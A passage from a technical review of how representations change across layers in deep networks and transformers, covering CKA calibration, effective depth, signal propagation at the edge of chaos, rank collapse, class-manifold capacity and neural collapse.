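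Outliers have the same effect. If one input in 100 has a vector 100 times as long as the others in both layers, CKA is close to 1 no matter how the other 99 are arranged. Layers that share such an outlier will look like a block of near-identical layers. When the rows are token vectors, a first token with massive activations can easily cause this.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proposed a correction for the effect of width and for the effect of reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, as researchers comparing two models often do. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models get a higher maximum by chance.

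Their method shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its vectors no longer belong to the same inputs as the other model's. It applies the same shuffle to all of that model's layers and recomputes the final statistic, including any search for a maximum. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated representations exceed only 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

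max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

A raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.2, and a raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a common representation as they grow, even across images and text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, linear CKA rose with the language model's ability (a correlation of 0.86). After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with scale. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. With k neighbours and n inputs, this score has a chance level of only k/(n − 1), about 1% in their tests, whatever the width of the layers. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are. Gröger and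 colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the two kinds of score test claims of different strength. Agreement about neighbours is close to the weakest form of alignment, so it can increase without the full agreement claimed in the Platonic hypothesis.

Calibration against a shuffled baseline is less useful for comparing layers of the same model. The baseline represents no relationship, but two points in one residual stream are always related, because the later vector is the earlier one plus the updates made in between.

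### What a single layer adds

Measuring the update itself avoids this problem. If a layer's attention adds a to the stream h and its MLP block adds m, the ratio ‖a + m‖/‖h‖ measures the relative size of the change. The cosine between a + m and h roughly indicates the kind of change. It is positive if the layer strengthens what is there, negative if it erases, and near zero if it writes in a new direction.

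In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured both in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The relative size of the updates dropped sharply around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, the cosine changed from mostly negative to positive. They point out that when a layer erases one thing while writing another, the cosine can fail to show the new material.

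A small update may still matter a great deal. To find out, researchers have to change the layers and observe the output.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers, on random text from a large public collection. They either deleted one layer, so that its input passed unchanged to the next layer, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

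Deleting or swapping layers did most of its damage at the two ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer broke every model, leaving it with a nearly uniform distribution over the next token. Lad and colleagues think this layer is an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models but not in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping did less harm than deleting, so the work of some neighbouring layers probably doesn't depend on their order.

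One proposal divides a model's layers into four stages: joining tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the result. Other measurements, across 16 models, fit this outline. Probes for the meaning of an ambiguous word did best in the middle layers. Units that promote particular next tokens appeared from about the midpoint and were most common at 85% of the depth, before units that suppress tokens outnumbered them. But the boundaries between stages are gradual, and a model that can lose one layer can't necessarily lose many. Csordás and colleagues cite a study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general knowledge test but a larger effect on maths.

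### Whether models use their depth

Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers, but measured how much this changed the updates of each later layer. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though both affected the current prediction about as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on the predictions for later tokens. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and produces few intermediate results for later use.

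Csordás and colleagues tested whether models rely on later layers for harder problems, as they should if they compute in steps. They calculated the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. This average did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small increase.

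When linear maps were trained from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model, layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model may spread the same computation over more layers, though the maps may miss computations that only the larger model performs.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They defined effective depth as the point where the cosine turns from negative to positive. The table shows this depth as a share of all layers for the instruction-tuned models, on tasks from everyday sentence completion to competition maths.

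| Model | Layers | Sentence completion | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The share doesn't grow steadily with size or difficulty, and versions trained to write out long reasoning didn't use more depth either. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models reason better because they write more, without deeper computation per token. But school maths scores higher than sentence completion in all four rows, so "no adaptation" may be slightly too strong. The size of the share also depends on the definition. When Hu and colleagues instead measured the depth at which the model's output step gives roughly the final prediction, most shares were between 0.8 and 0.95, though they acknowledge this version is somewhat unstable.

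*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), however, reports evidence from a relational reasoning task that transformers can adapt their depth to difficulty. The evidence was clearest in models trained under a less constrained regime, which reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the task was easier. Similarly, small transformers that Csordás and colleagues had trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps. Using the same depth for every problem is therefore probably not a necessary feature of transformers, and may come from how large language models are trained.

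Extra layers seem to help even if they add no new steps. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 openly available base models, after controlling for other aspects of size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that many similar layers make slightly different errors that partly cancel, an effect called ensemble averaging. If those errors were independent, the average squared error would be inversely proportional to the number of layers, so going from 40 layers to 80 would halve it.

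## How differences between inputs survive in random deep networks

Even before training, when a network's weights are random, its layers change how similar the representations of two inputs are. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated this change with mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the many influences on one part of a system with their average. They proposed the result as a baseline for judging what is special about trained networks. It also helps predict how deep a network can be before training fails, because a difference between inputs that disappears partway through the layers can't affect the output.

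### Two recursions

Take layers of N units each, and let h_i be the value of unit i before the activation function φ. Each layer computes

h_i = Σ_j W_ij φ(h_j) + b_i

where the h_j on the right belong to the layer below. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases b_i have variance σ_b². Let q be the average of h_i² over the layer, which is the vector's squared length divided by N.

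When we square h_i and average over the random weights, all products of two different weights vanish. What remains is σ_w² times the average of φ(h_j)², plus σ_b². In a very wide layer the h_j look like draws from a Gaussian with variance q, so an expectation over a standard Gaussian variable z can replace the average over units. This gives the length map:

q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²

The same argument works for the product of the values that two inputs give to one unit. If both inputs have settled at the length q*, and c is the correlation between their vectors (the cosine of the angle between them), the correlation map is

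c′ = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation c. Nothing else about the inputs matters. In simulations with 1,000 tanh units per layer, individual networks closely followed both maps. Lengths settled within about four layers and correlations within about 20.

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. The fate of two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the correlation map at that point:

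χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by χ₁. If χ₁ is below 1, the inputs converge and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ₁ is above 1, they separate and the network is in the chaotic phase. The boundary, χ₁ = 1, is called the edge of chaos. In a tanh network, large weights push the network toward chaos, while large biases push it toward order because both inputs receive the same biases.

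In the chaotic phase, the correlation between any two distinct inputs settles at the same value c* below 1, however similar they were at the start. This leaves all inputs equally different from one another, which erases the original pattern of similarities, just as the ordered phase does by making all inputs look the same. Mutual information need not fall in either phase, because for a finite list of inputs it stays constant as long as their vectors remain distinct.

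Chaos lets a network compute complicated functions. When Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random tanh networks in the chaotic phase, the circle's length grew exponentially with depth and it stayed sharply curved. With a single hidden layer, the length can grow only as the square root of the width.

### The depth scale

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how fast correlations approach their final value. After many layers, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−ℓ/ξ), where ℓ is the number of layers and ξ is the depth scale. Over ξ layers, the gap falls to 1/e of its size, or about 37%. In the ordered phase,

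ξ = −1 / ln χ₁

With a slope of 0.9, each layer keeps 90% of a small squared difference. After 20 layers, 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of it remains, and the distance itself falls to √0.12 ≈ 35% of its original value. The depth scale is 1/|ln 0.9| ≈ 9.5 layers. It rises to about 99 layers with a slope of 0.99 and becomes infinite at the edge of chaos.

Information about the lengths of inputs has its own depth scale, which is much shorter than the one for correlations and stays finite even at the edge of chaos. As *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) points out, a network can preserve the correlations between inputs and still quickly lose the information in their lengths.

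The slope χ₁ also affects training. Backpropagation carries the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, from the output back to the early layers. In the mean-field calculation, each layer multiplies the gradient's squared size by χ₁, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, although their derivation assumes that the backward pass uses new random weights instead of those from the forward pass.

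They then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with initial weight variances σ_w² from 1 to 4. Training worked when the depth was at most about six depth scales, a number the theory doesn't explain. This limit didn't visibly depend on the dataset, the training time or the optimiser. For a slope of 0.9, it would be about 57 layers, where only e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.25% of the squared difference is left.

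Near the edge of chaos, gradients stay stable and correlations survive, so these experiments can't separate their effects. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, makes this possible. Gradients can still keep their size, but two copies of the same input pass through different random masks and drift apart, so the depth scale for correlations stays finite everywhere. Switching off 1% of units limited trainable networks to about 100 layers, and the correlation depth scale predicted which networks would train. This is good evidence that preserving differences between inputs matters independently of gradient size.

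A network that trains may still generalise poorly. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which initialising a network at the edge of chaos was not enough for good generalisation.

### Slow loss at the edge of chaos

An infinite depth scale means only that the loss is no longer exponential. A ReLU unit has slope 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the other half, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2, and the network is at the boundary when σ_w² = 2 and there are no biases. Lengths then stay constant, and the correlation map becomes

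c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c (π − arccos c)] / π

Two orthogonal inputs start at c = 0. After one layer their correlation is 1/π ≈ 0.32. After two it is (0.948 + 0.603)/π ≈ 0.49, and after ten it is 0.87. The remaining gap, 1 − c, eventually shrinks as 1/ℓ². (Schoenholz and colleagues left ReLU out of their theory because with larger weights the lengths grow without limit.)

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the gap shrinks as 1/ℓ. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the approximate formula

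ε_ℓ = ε₀ / (1 + κ ε₀ ℓ)

where ε = 1 − c and κ grows with how far the signal reaches into the curved part of the activation function. With κ = 0.02, a pair of inputs that starts with a gap of 0.5 has a gap of 0.25 after 100 layers, while a pair that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.083. The first gap was five times the second and is now three times. As depth increases, all gaps approach 1/(κℓ), so the edge of chaos delays the loss of similarity information but prevents it only if the network is linear.

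### Residual connections and normalisation

A residual connection dilutes these changes. Suppose each layer adds to the vector h an update a fraction α as long as h, computed by a random ReLU layer. The update's random weights make it perpendicular to h on average, so squared lengths and dot products simply add. If R(c) is the ReLU map above, the correlation becomes

c′ = (c + α² R(c)) / (1 + α²)

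For two inputs that start orthogonal, α² = 0.1 gives the right-hand column:

| Layers | Correlation without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

The drawback is that the squared length grows by 10% per layer, or nearly 14,000-fold over 100 layers. Normalising the vector before each update keeps every update the same absolute size, so the squared length after 100 layers is only 11 times its initial value. Each update is also a smaller share of the stream than the one before, so the correlation changes more and more slowly. Without a residual connection, normalisation can still control lengths, but it can't by itself stop two inputs from becoming parallel, because rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction.

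### Rank collapse in transformers

In a transformer, the tokens of a single text can also become alike. An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors that token can attend to, followed by a linear map, and repeated averaging removes differences. In the extreme case, all tokens have the same vector, so the matrix of token vectors has rank one. Researchers call this rank collapse. Two texts can still differ after rank collapse, since each could collapse to a different vector.

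Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this can happen in a network made only of attention layers. Let r measure how far the token vectors are from one common vector. After L layers with H heads each,

r_L ≤ (4βH / √d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L)

where β bounds the size of the weights and d is the dimension of the vectors that attention compares. If the bracket equals 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

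The cube comes from softmax, which ignores any constant added to all of a token's attention scores. The attention patterns of two tokens can therefore differ only through a term that is quadratic in the differences between tokens. When the tokens are similar, their attention patterns are almost identical, and averaging the tokens' small differences under these patterns leaves a difference of third order.

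Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on 128-token passages from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. In theory, the MLP blocks should slow the collapse by stretching small differences. They didn't seem to help in these experiments, but removing the residual connections from a trained model also gives its MLP blocks inputs unlike those they received in training.

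Residual connections can preserve differences between inputs because they let a signal skip any layer. One path skips every layer and carries the original differences to the output, but other paths could cancel or outweigh them. Dong and colleagues proved only that infinitely many weight settings preserve the differences, such as those in which every attention head outputs zero. Trained language models seem to come close to this in places, since heads that attend mainly to an attention sink add almost nothing to the residual stream.

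Even with residual connections, tokens can become nearly parallel. Suppose 100 perpendicular tokens of length 1 all attend equally to one another, with normalisation before each layer and random weights. The cosine between two tokens is 0.01 after one layer, 0.22 after five and 0.72 after ten. Every token receives the same update, so the difference between two tokens stays the same, but by the tenth layer the part they share has grown larger than that difference.

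When rank collapse is complete, a head's output is the same wherever it attends, so the weights that control attention get no useful gradient. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* reports that rank collapse at initialization hinders training.

### Tokens as particles

A second line of work treats each token as a particle and depth as time. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) showed that when attention weights are the same at every layer, tokens tend to gather around limiting objects whose positions depend on the initial tokens. The kind of object depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix, which determines what attention copies. For one-dimensional tokens, the attention matrix converges to a low-rank matrix of zeros and ones, so the other tokens attend to a few leaders.

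If normalisation keeps the tokens on a sphere in a space of at least three dimensions, they eventually cluster no matter how sharply attention focuses. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) collects this and related results under simplifying assumptions about the weights. It also proves that the tokens cluster exponentially fast when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, which is often not the case for long texts.

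Real transformers have a fixed number of layers, so the intermediate states may matter more than the state the tokens would eventually reach. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes long-lived intermediate states in which the tokens form several clusters before these merge. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) proves that a very large number of tokens, initially spread evenly over the sphere, stays close to such a state, whose structure depends on how sharply attention focuses. A network whose last layer falls at this stage would still distinguish groups of tokens. Rigollet also shows that the common normalisation schemes change the speed of contraction. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' conclusion that normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse.

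These models mostly leave out the MLP blocks. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues included them, along with residual connections and normalisation, in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (2024). They started from n tokens of equal length with the same angle between every pair, so the squared length and the dot product describe the whole arrangement. Attention pulls the tokens together, while the nonlinear MLP blocks can push them apart. The tokens collapse onto a line in the ordered phase, but in the chaotic phase they repel one another and settle at equal angles.

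In a plain network, the boundary between order and chaos is also the boundary between vanishing and exploding gradients. In a transformer the two boundaries differ, which gives four phases. Cowsik and colleagues derived one exponent for the angles between tokens and another for the gradients. In their experiments, the two exponents, computed before training, predicted the final test loss well, and the loss was lowest when both were zero. Theories of random networks usually have weaker evidence than this. However, the calculation assumes random weights, a single attention head and tokens that can all attend to one another, which tokens in today's language models cannot do.

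Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) used a related theory in *Transformers Get Stable* to choose initial weights that keep the size of signals and gradients constant. They trained transformers with 1,000 layers.

### What the theory leaves out

Real layers have finite width, so the averages in the recursions fluctuate. If each layer multiplied a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean over many networks would stay the same, but in a typical network it would fall by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Caesar calculated this effect for real activation functions. In a network of width N, the logarithm of a small squared distance changes per layer by an average of

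ln χ₁ + a₁/N

where a₁ is negative. For a tanh network with σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68. With 64 units per layer, a typical network at the infinite-width edge of chaos therefore keeps e^(−1.68 × 96/64) ≈ 8% of a squared difference over 96 layers. Gradients follow the same law, and Caesar's simulations also gave 8% for them. Slightly larger initial weights raised this to 83%. With 4,096 units, the same formula gives 96% even without the correction, so the effect matters mainly in networks that are deep relative to their width.

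The distinction between typical and average networks may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether finite width moves the edge of chaos. Caesar's results come from a single-author preprint, and the prediction for orthogonal weight matrices is off by 13% to 18% for reasons Caesar hasn't identified.

In a finite network, sensitivity also varies from input to input. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, note that even if small differences neither grow nor shrink on average, they may grow strongly around some inputs and cause training to fail. *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks* (2022) found that if Gaussian weights are replaced by weights of which a few are far larger than the rest, the edge of chaos widens from a line into a region.

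Learned weights are harder to analyze than random ones. In the standard infinite-width limit, training changes each unit's value by an amount proportional to 1/√N in a layer of N units, or roughly 1% for 10,000 units. The similarities between inputs therefore stay as the random weights set them, and the network only learns how to use them. Feature-learning theories scale the weights and learning rates differently, so that the representations change substantially however wide the layers are. These theories need additional equations to describe how the similarities change during training. The random-weight theory still describes the network before training, and *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) calls avoiding rank collapse at that stage a prerequisite for feature learning in deep attention networks. It also argues that using the same weights at every layer, as Geshkovski and colleagues did,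 is a reasonable approximation to a trained deep transformer.

The recursions also leave out the structure of the data. Two photographs of one dog in different light may have the same correlation as photographs of a dog and a cat, and a wide random network will treat both pairs alike. A trained classifier has to shrink the first difference and keep the second. Some evidence suggests that training has this effect. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes work on fully connected classifiers in which small differences grew most along ridges in input space that separate the classes. According to the same paper, nobody has measured this growth rate in language models.

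## How classes become separable with depth

Trained classifiers, unlike networks with random weights, bring the vectors for different dogs close together relative to their distance from the vectors for cats. Researchers have measured this by calculating how many classes a linear readout could separate in a given layer, and by comparing the scatter within classes with the distance between them.

### How many points a hyperplane can separate

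A linear readout divides the layer's space in two with a flat surface called a hyperplane. Suppose P points in an N-dimensional space each get a random label, plus or minus. There are 2^P possible labellings. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of them a hyperplane through the origin can produce, provided that no N of the points are linearly dependent:

2 × [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1) ]

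Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane, the count is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly one half when P = 2N, and the drop around that point gets sharper as N grows. With 100 units, a hyperplane can produce more than 99.99% of the labellings for 150 points, half for 200 points, and fewer than one in a thousand for 250 points. The capacity for single random points is therefore two per unit.

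*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) describes how Elizabeth Gardner extended this result with the replica method. Gardner required every point to lie at least a distance κ, the margin, from the hyperplane. If κ is measured in units of a point's typical distance from a random hyperplane, the capacity falls from 2 at κ = 0 to roughly 1/κ² when κ is large.

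### From points to class manifolds

A class manifold is the set of vectors that a layer produces for all the inputs in a class. The name comes from cases where these vectors form a continuous surface, as they do for photographs of one dog from every angle. Researchers also use it for a set of separate points, such as the vectors for 50 dog photographs.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended the theory from points to manifolds. All members of a class share one label, plus or minus, which is chosen at random and is unrelated to the network's own task. The manifold capacity is the largest number of classes per unit for which a hyperplane can separate the two labels with high probability. If the capacity is high enough for the classes at hand, a linear readout can split them into almost any two groups, such as dogs and lorries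 against cats and ships.

The two extremes of class size give simple bounds on capacity. If every class shrinks to a point, the capacity is 2. If every class extends without limit in D directions, the hyperplane must run parallel to all of those directions. P classes use up PD of the N dimensions, so the readout must separate the P centres in the remaining N − PD. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 10, a layer of 1,000 units can therefore separate between 95 and 2,000 classes, a range too wide to be useful.

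### Radius, dimension and centre correlation

To narrow this range, Chung and colleagues examined which part of each class determines the hyperplane. The hyperplane with the largest margin depends on only one representative point per class, the anchor point, so replacing each class with its anchor point would leave that hyperplane unchanged. The anchor point moves when the other classes change position, because a different part of the class then lies nearest the hyperplane.

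Averaging over these movements gives two numbers. The effective radius R is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor point from the centre of its class, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. The effective dimension D measures how many directions the anchor point moves in. It is the average of (t·ŝ)², where t is a random Gaussian vector that represents the influence of the other classes, and ŝ is the direction from the centre to the anchor point.

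For a small ball, R and D are its ordinary radius and dimension. For an elongated shape, D can be much lower than the number of directions in which the shape extends. One of the examples in the paper is an ellipsoid with radius r in 10 directions and 0.1r in another 190. When it is small, its effective dimension is

D = (Σ Rᵢ²)² / Σ Rᵢ⁴ = 11.9² / 10.02 ≈ 14

where the Rᵢ are the 200 radii and r cancels. The intrinsic dimension that nearest-neighbour methods try to estimate is 200 for the same shape.

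A class with radius R and dimension D behaves roughly like a single point that has to keep a margin of R√D. After adjusting for the length of the anchor vector, √(1 + R²), and inserting the result into Gardner's 1/κ², the capacity is approximately

(1 + 1/R²) / D

The approximation requires the dimension to be at least about 5, R√D to be large, and any extra margin to be small compared with R√D. The table compares it with the fuller formula it comes from, with the extra margin set to zero.

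| Radius R | Dimension D | R√D | Approximate capacity | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.7 |

In the first row, 1,000 units can separate about 20 classes. Halving the dimension doubles this number, and halving the radius multiplies it by about 2.5. In the last row, the approximation is meaningless because it exceeds the absolute limit of 2.

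Capacity is measured in classes per unit, so a wide layer can separate more classes than a narrow layer with a higher capacity. A layer of 4,000 units with a capacity of 0.05 can separate 200 classes, while a layer of 1,000 units with a capacity of 0.1 can separate only 100.

The theory assumes that layers are very wide and that classes lie in independent random directions. Real classes don't, and the centres for "wolf" and "husky", for example, probably point in similar directions. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this similarity with the centre correlation, the average absolute correlation between pairs of class centres. When it is high, the centres occupy only some of the available dimensions, and the capacity is lower. Uri Cohen and colleagues refined the theory in 2019 to allow for such correlations,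 and researchers have applied the method to networks for vision, speech and language.

Random labels also make the task harder than ordinary recognition, in which a readout picks out one class from all the others. If only a small fraction f of the labels are positive, the capacity for single points grows in proportion to 1/(f |ln f|). Chung and colleagues found that such sparse labels increase the capacity for classes only if fR² is much smaller than 1. For very large classes, the capacity stays near 1/D even when f is tiny.

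### Radius and dimension in GoogLeNet

Chung's thesis applied these measures to the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet. The class centres were surprisingly highly correlated, so Chung selected 22 classes whose centres had correlations of only about 0.3, and measured a random subset of the units in each of several layers.

The effective radius fell steadily from the pixels to the output, with the largest drop in the early layers. The product R√D and the correlation between centres fell too. All three changes should raise the capacity. But Chung selected the classes for their low correlation, so they may not represent the classes that are hardest to tell apart.

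The effective dimension stayed close to 2 ln m in every layer, where m is the number of images per class, and Chung warned that the number of samples may therefore determine the estimate. A rough calculation supports this warning if the m vectors of a class are equally far from their centre and nearly perpendicular to each other, as scattered points in a high-dimensional space tend to be. The anchor point is then the vector that reaches furthest along a random Gaussian direction. Its projection is the largest of m independent Gaussian numbers, and for large m the square of that maximum is about 2 ln m. This gives 13.8 for 1,000 images and 9.2 for 100, whatever the true shape of the class. Comparisons between layers therefore need the same number of images per class, and even then a constant dimension may only mean that the estimate has reached the limit set by that number.

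### Where networks store memorised labels

A network can learn labels that follow no rule, but only by memorising them. To find out where in the network this memorisation happens, Stephenson and colleagues assigned random labels to half the training images in CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, for up to 1,000 epochs, until it reproduced nearly all the labels, right and wrong. They then measured the capacity of each layer with 50 images per class.

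The mislabelled images can be grouped either by the random label the network learned or by the true label, which was not used in training. The table compares the epoch of highest test accuracy with the end of training.

| Images | Grouped by | Capacity at the best epoch | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | True label | Rises with depth | About the same |
| Mislabelled | Random label | Near the minimum in all layers | Rises abruptly in the last layers |
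| Mislabelled | True label | Rises with depth | Falls in the last layers |
| Test images | True label | Rises with depth | Falls in the last layers |

The minimum capacity is 2/50 = 0.04, the value for 50 unrelated points per class. At the best epoch, the network classified many of the mislabelled images by their true labels, despite training on the wrong ones. By the end of training, its early layers still grouped these images by their true labels, but its last layers grouped them by their random labels.

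Stephenson and colleagues then reset the weights of a single layer in the trained network to their values at an earlier epoch. Resetting the last convolutional layer restored more than 90% of the best test accuracy, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. Resetting early layers did not have this effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than the capacity measurements alone because it tests the effect of changing the network. It doesn't prove that the reset layer holds all the memorised labels, since several layers may store them jointly and fail once one layer changes.

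Vanishing gradients don't explain why memorisation didn't affect the early layers, because the gradients in those layers stayed large until well after memorisation. Stephenson and colleagues explain why memorisation comes late in training. Correctly labelled images share features with others in their class, so early in training their contributions to the gradient add up, while those of randomly labelled images largely cancel. This doesn't explain the abrupt change with depth, which they list as an open question.

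AlexNet and ResNet-18, the other networks tested on CIFAR-100, behaved similarly. On a larger dataset, Tiny ImageNet, training didn't reach full memorisation, so those results cover only part of the process. Random labels are also an extreme case, and a network may store an unusual but correctly labelled photograph differently.

The experiment also shows that high separability on the training examples isn't good in itself, since the last layers became better at separating meaningless groups. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that too much separation can lead to overfitting, because the features that help with new examples require some entanglement between classes.

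Effective dimension also varied with network width. Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at different widths with 10% random labels. As the width grew, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The effective dimension of the test classes fell, rose and fell again, while radius and centre correlation changed steadily. The cause of this pattern in effective dimension is unknown.

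### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a state they called neural collapse, which classifiers approach if training continues after they fit all their training examples. In the last layer before the output, the vectors for examples of each class converge on their class mean. The class means, measured from their average, become equally long and form equal angles with one another.

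These conditions fix the angle. Let C be the number of classes, and let each mean have length 1. The means add up to zero because we measure them from their own average, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length consists of C terms equal to 1 and C(C − 1) terms equal to the cosine between two different means:

C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

With two classes, the class means point in opposite directions, and with three they are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means is −0.11 and the angle is about 96 degrees. With 1,000 classes, the means are almost perpendicular. For a given number of classes, no arrangement makes the largest cosine between any two means lower than this.

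In terms of manifold capacity, the radius of each class manifold goes to zero and the class becomes a point. If the collapse were complete, the layer would encode only the class, and nobody could recover a dog's pose or the background from it. After any finite amount of training, small differences remain within each class and may still carry this information.

Neural collapse concerns the last layer and the training examples, so a network can show it and still misclassify new images. The regular geometry also requires classes of similar size. If some classes have far fewer examples than others, the directions of the smaller classes can merge, which researchers call minority collapse. A model that stops training before it fits its examples is not expected to reach either state.

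### A constant factor per layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, looked for a similar regularity in the layers before the last. They measured what they call separation fuzziness,

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

where S_w is the covariance of the vectors around their class means, S_b is the covariance of the class means, and S_b⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts S_b only along directions in which the means differ. (This D is unrelated to the effective dimension above.) For each such direction, the formula divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, then adds up the ratios. If two equally large classes have means at −1 and +1 on a single unit, the variance between them is 1. A variance of 0.5 within each class then gives D = 0.5.

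He and Su trained plain networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on FashionMNIST, using three training methods. In all nine networks, the logarithm of D fell along an almost perfectly straight line from layer to layer, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. Each layer therefore multiplies the fuzziness by about the same factor ρ:

D_ℓ ≈ ρ^ℓ D₀

In one of the 20-layer networks, ρ was 0.818. The fuzziness halved every 3.45 layers, and after 19 layers about 2% of it was left.

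The pattern takes time to develop. Before training, fuzziness may increase with depth. Early in training, the lower layers reduce it fastest, and the upper layers catch up later. In a 20-layer network trained for 600 epochs, the straight line began to appear at about epoch 100, before neural collapse.

He and Su also give an argument for why equal factors might be desirable. Suppose a small disturbance of the weights adds ε to every layer's factor. Two layers with factors of 0.5 each reduce fuzziness to 0.25 of its initial value, and the disturbance changes this fraction by about (0.5 + 0.5)ε = ε. Factors of 0.25 and 1 give the same reduction, but the disturbance changes the fraction by about 1.25ε. In general, equal factors minimise the change. The argument assumes that the disturbance is the same in every layer, which He and Su consider improbable in practice.

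There are many exceptions to the law:

- It did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values over a batch of examples.
- In residual networks it failed from layer to layer, but held from block to block.
- It was less exact in some convolutional networks than in plain ones.
- It did not hold in the language model BERT, perhaps because BERT's layers build features of tokens, not of whole sentences.
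- Some networks that performed well on test data did not follow it.

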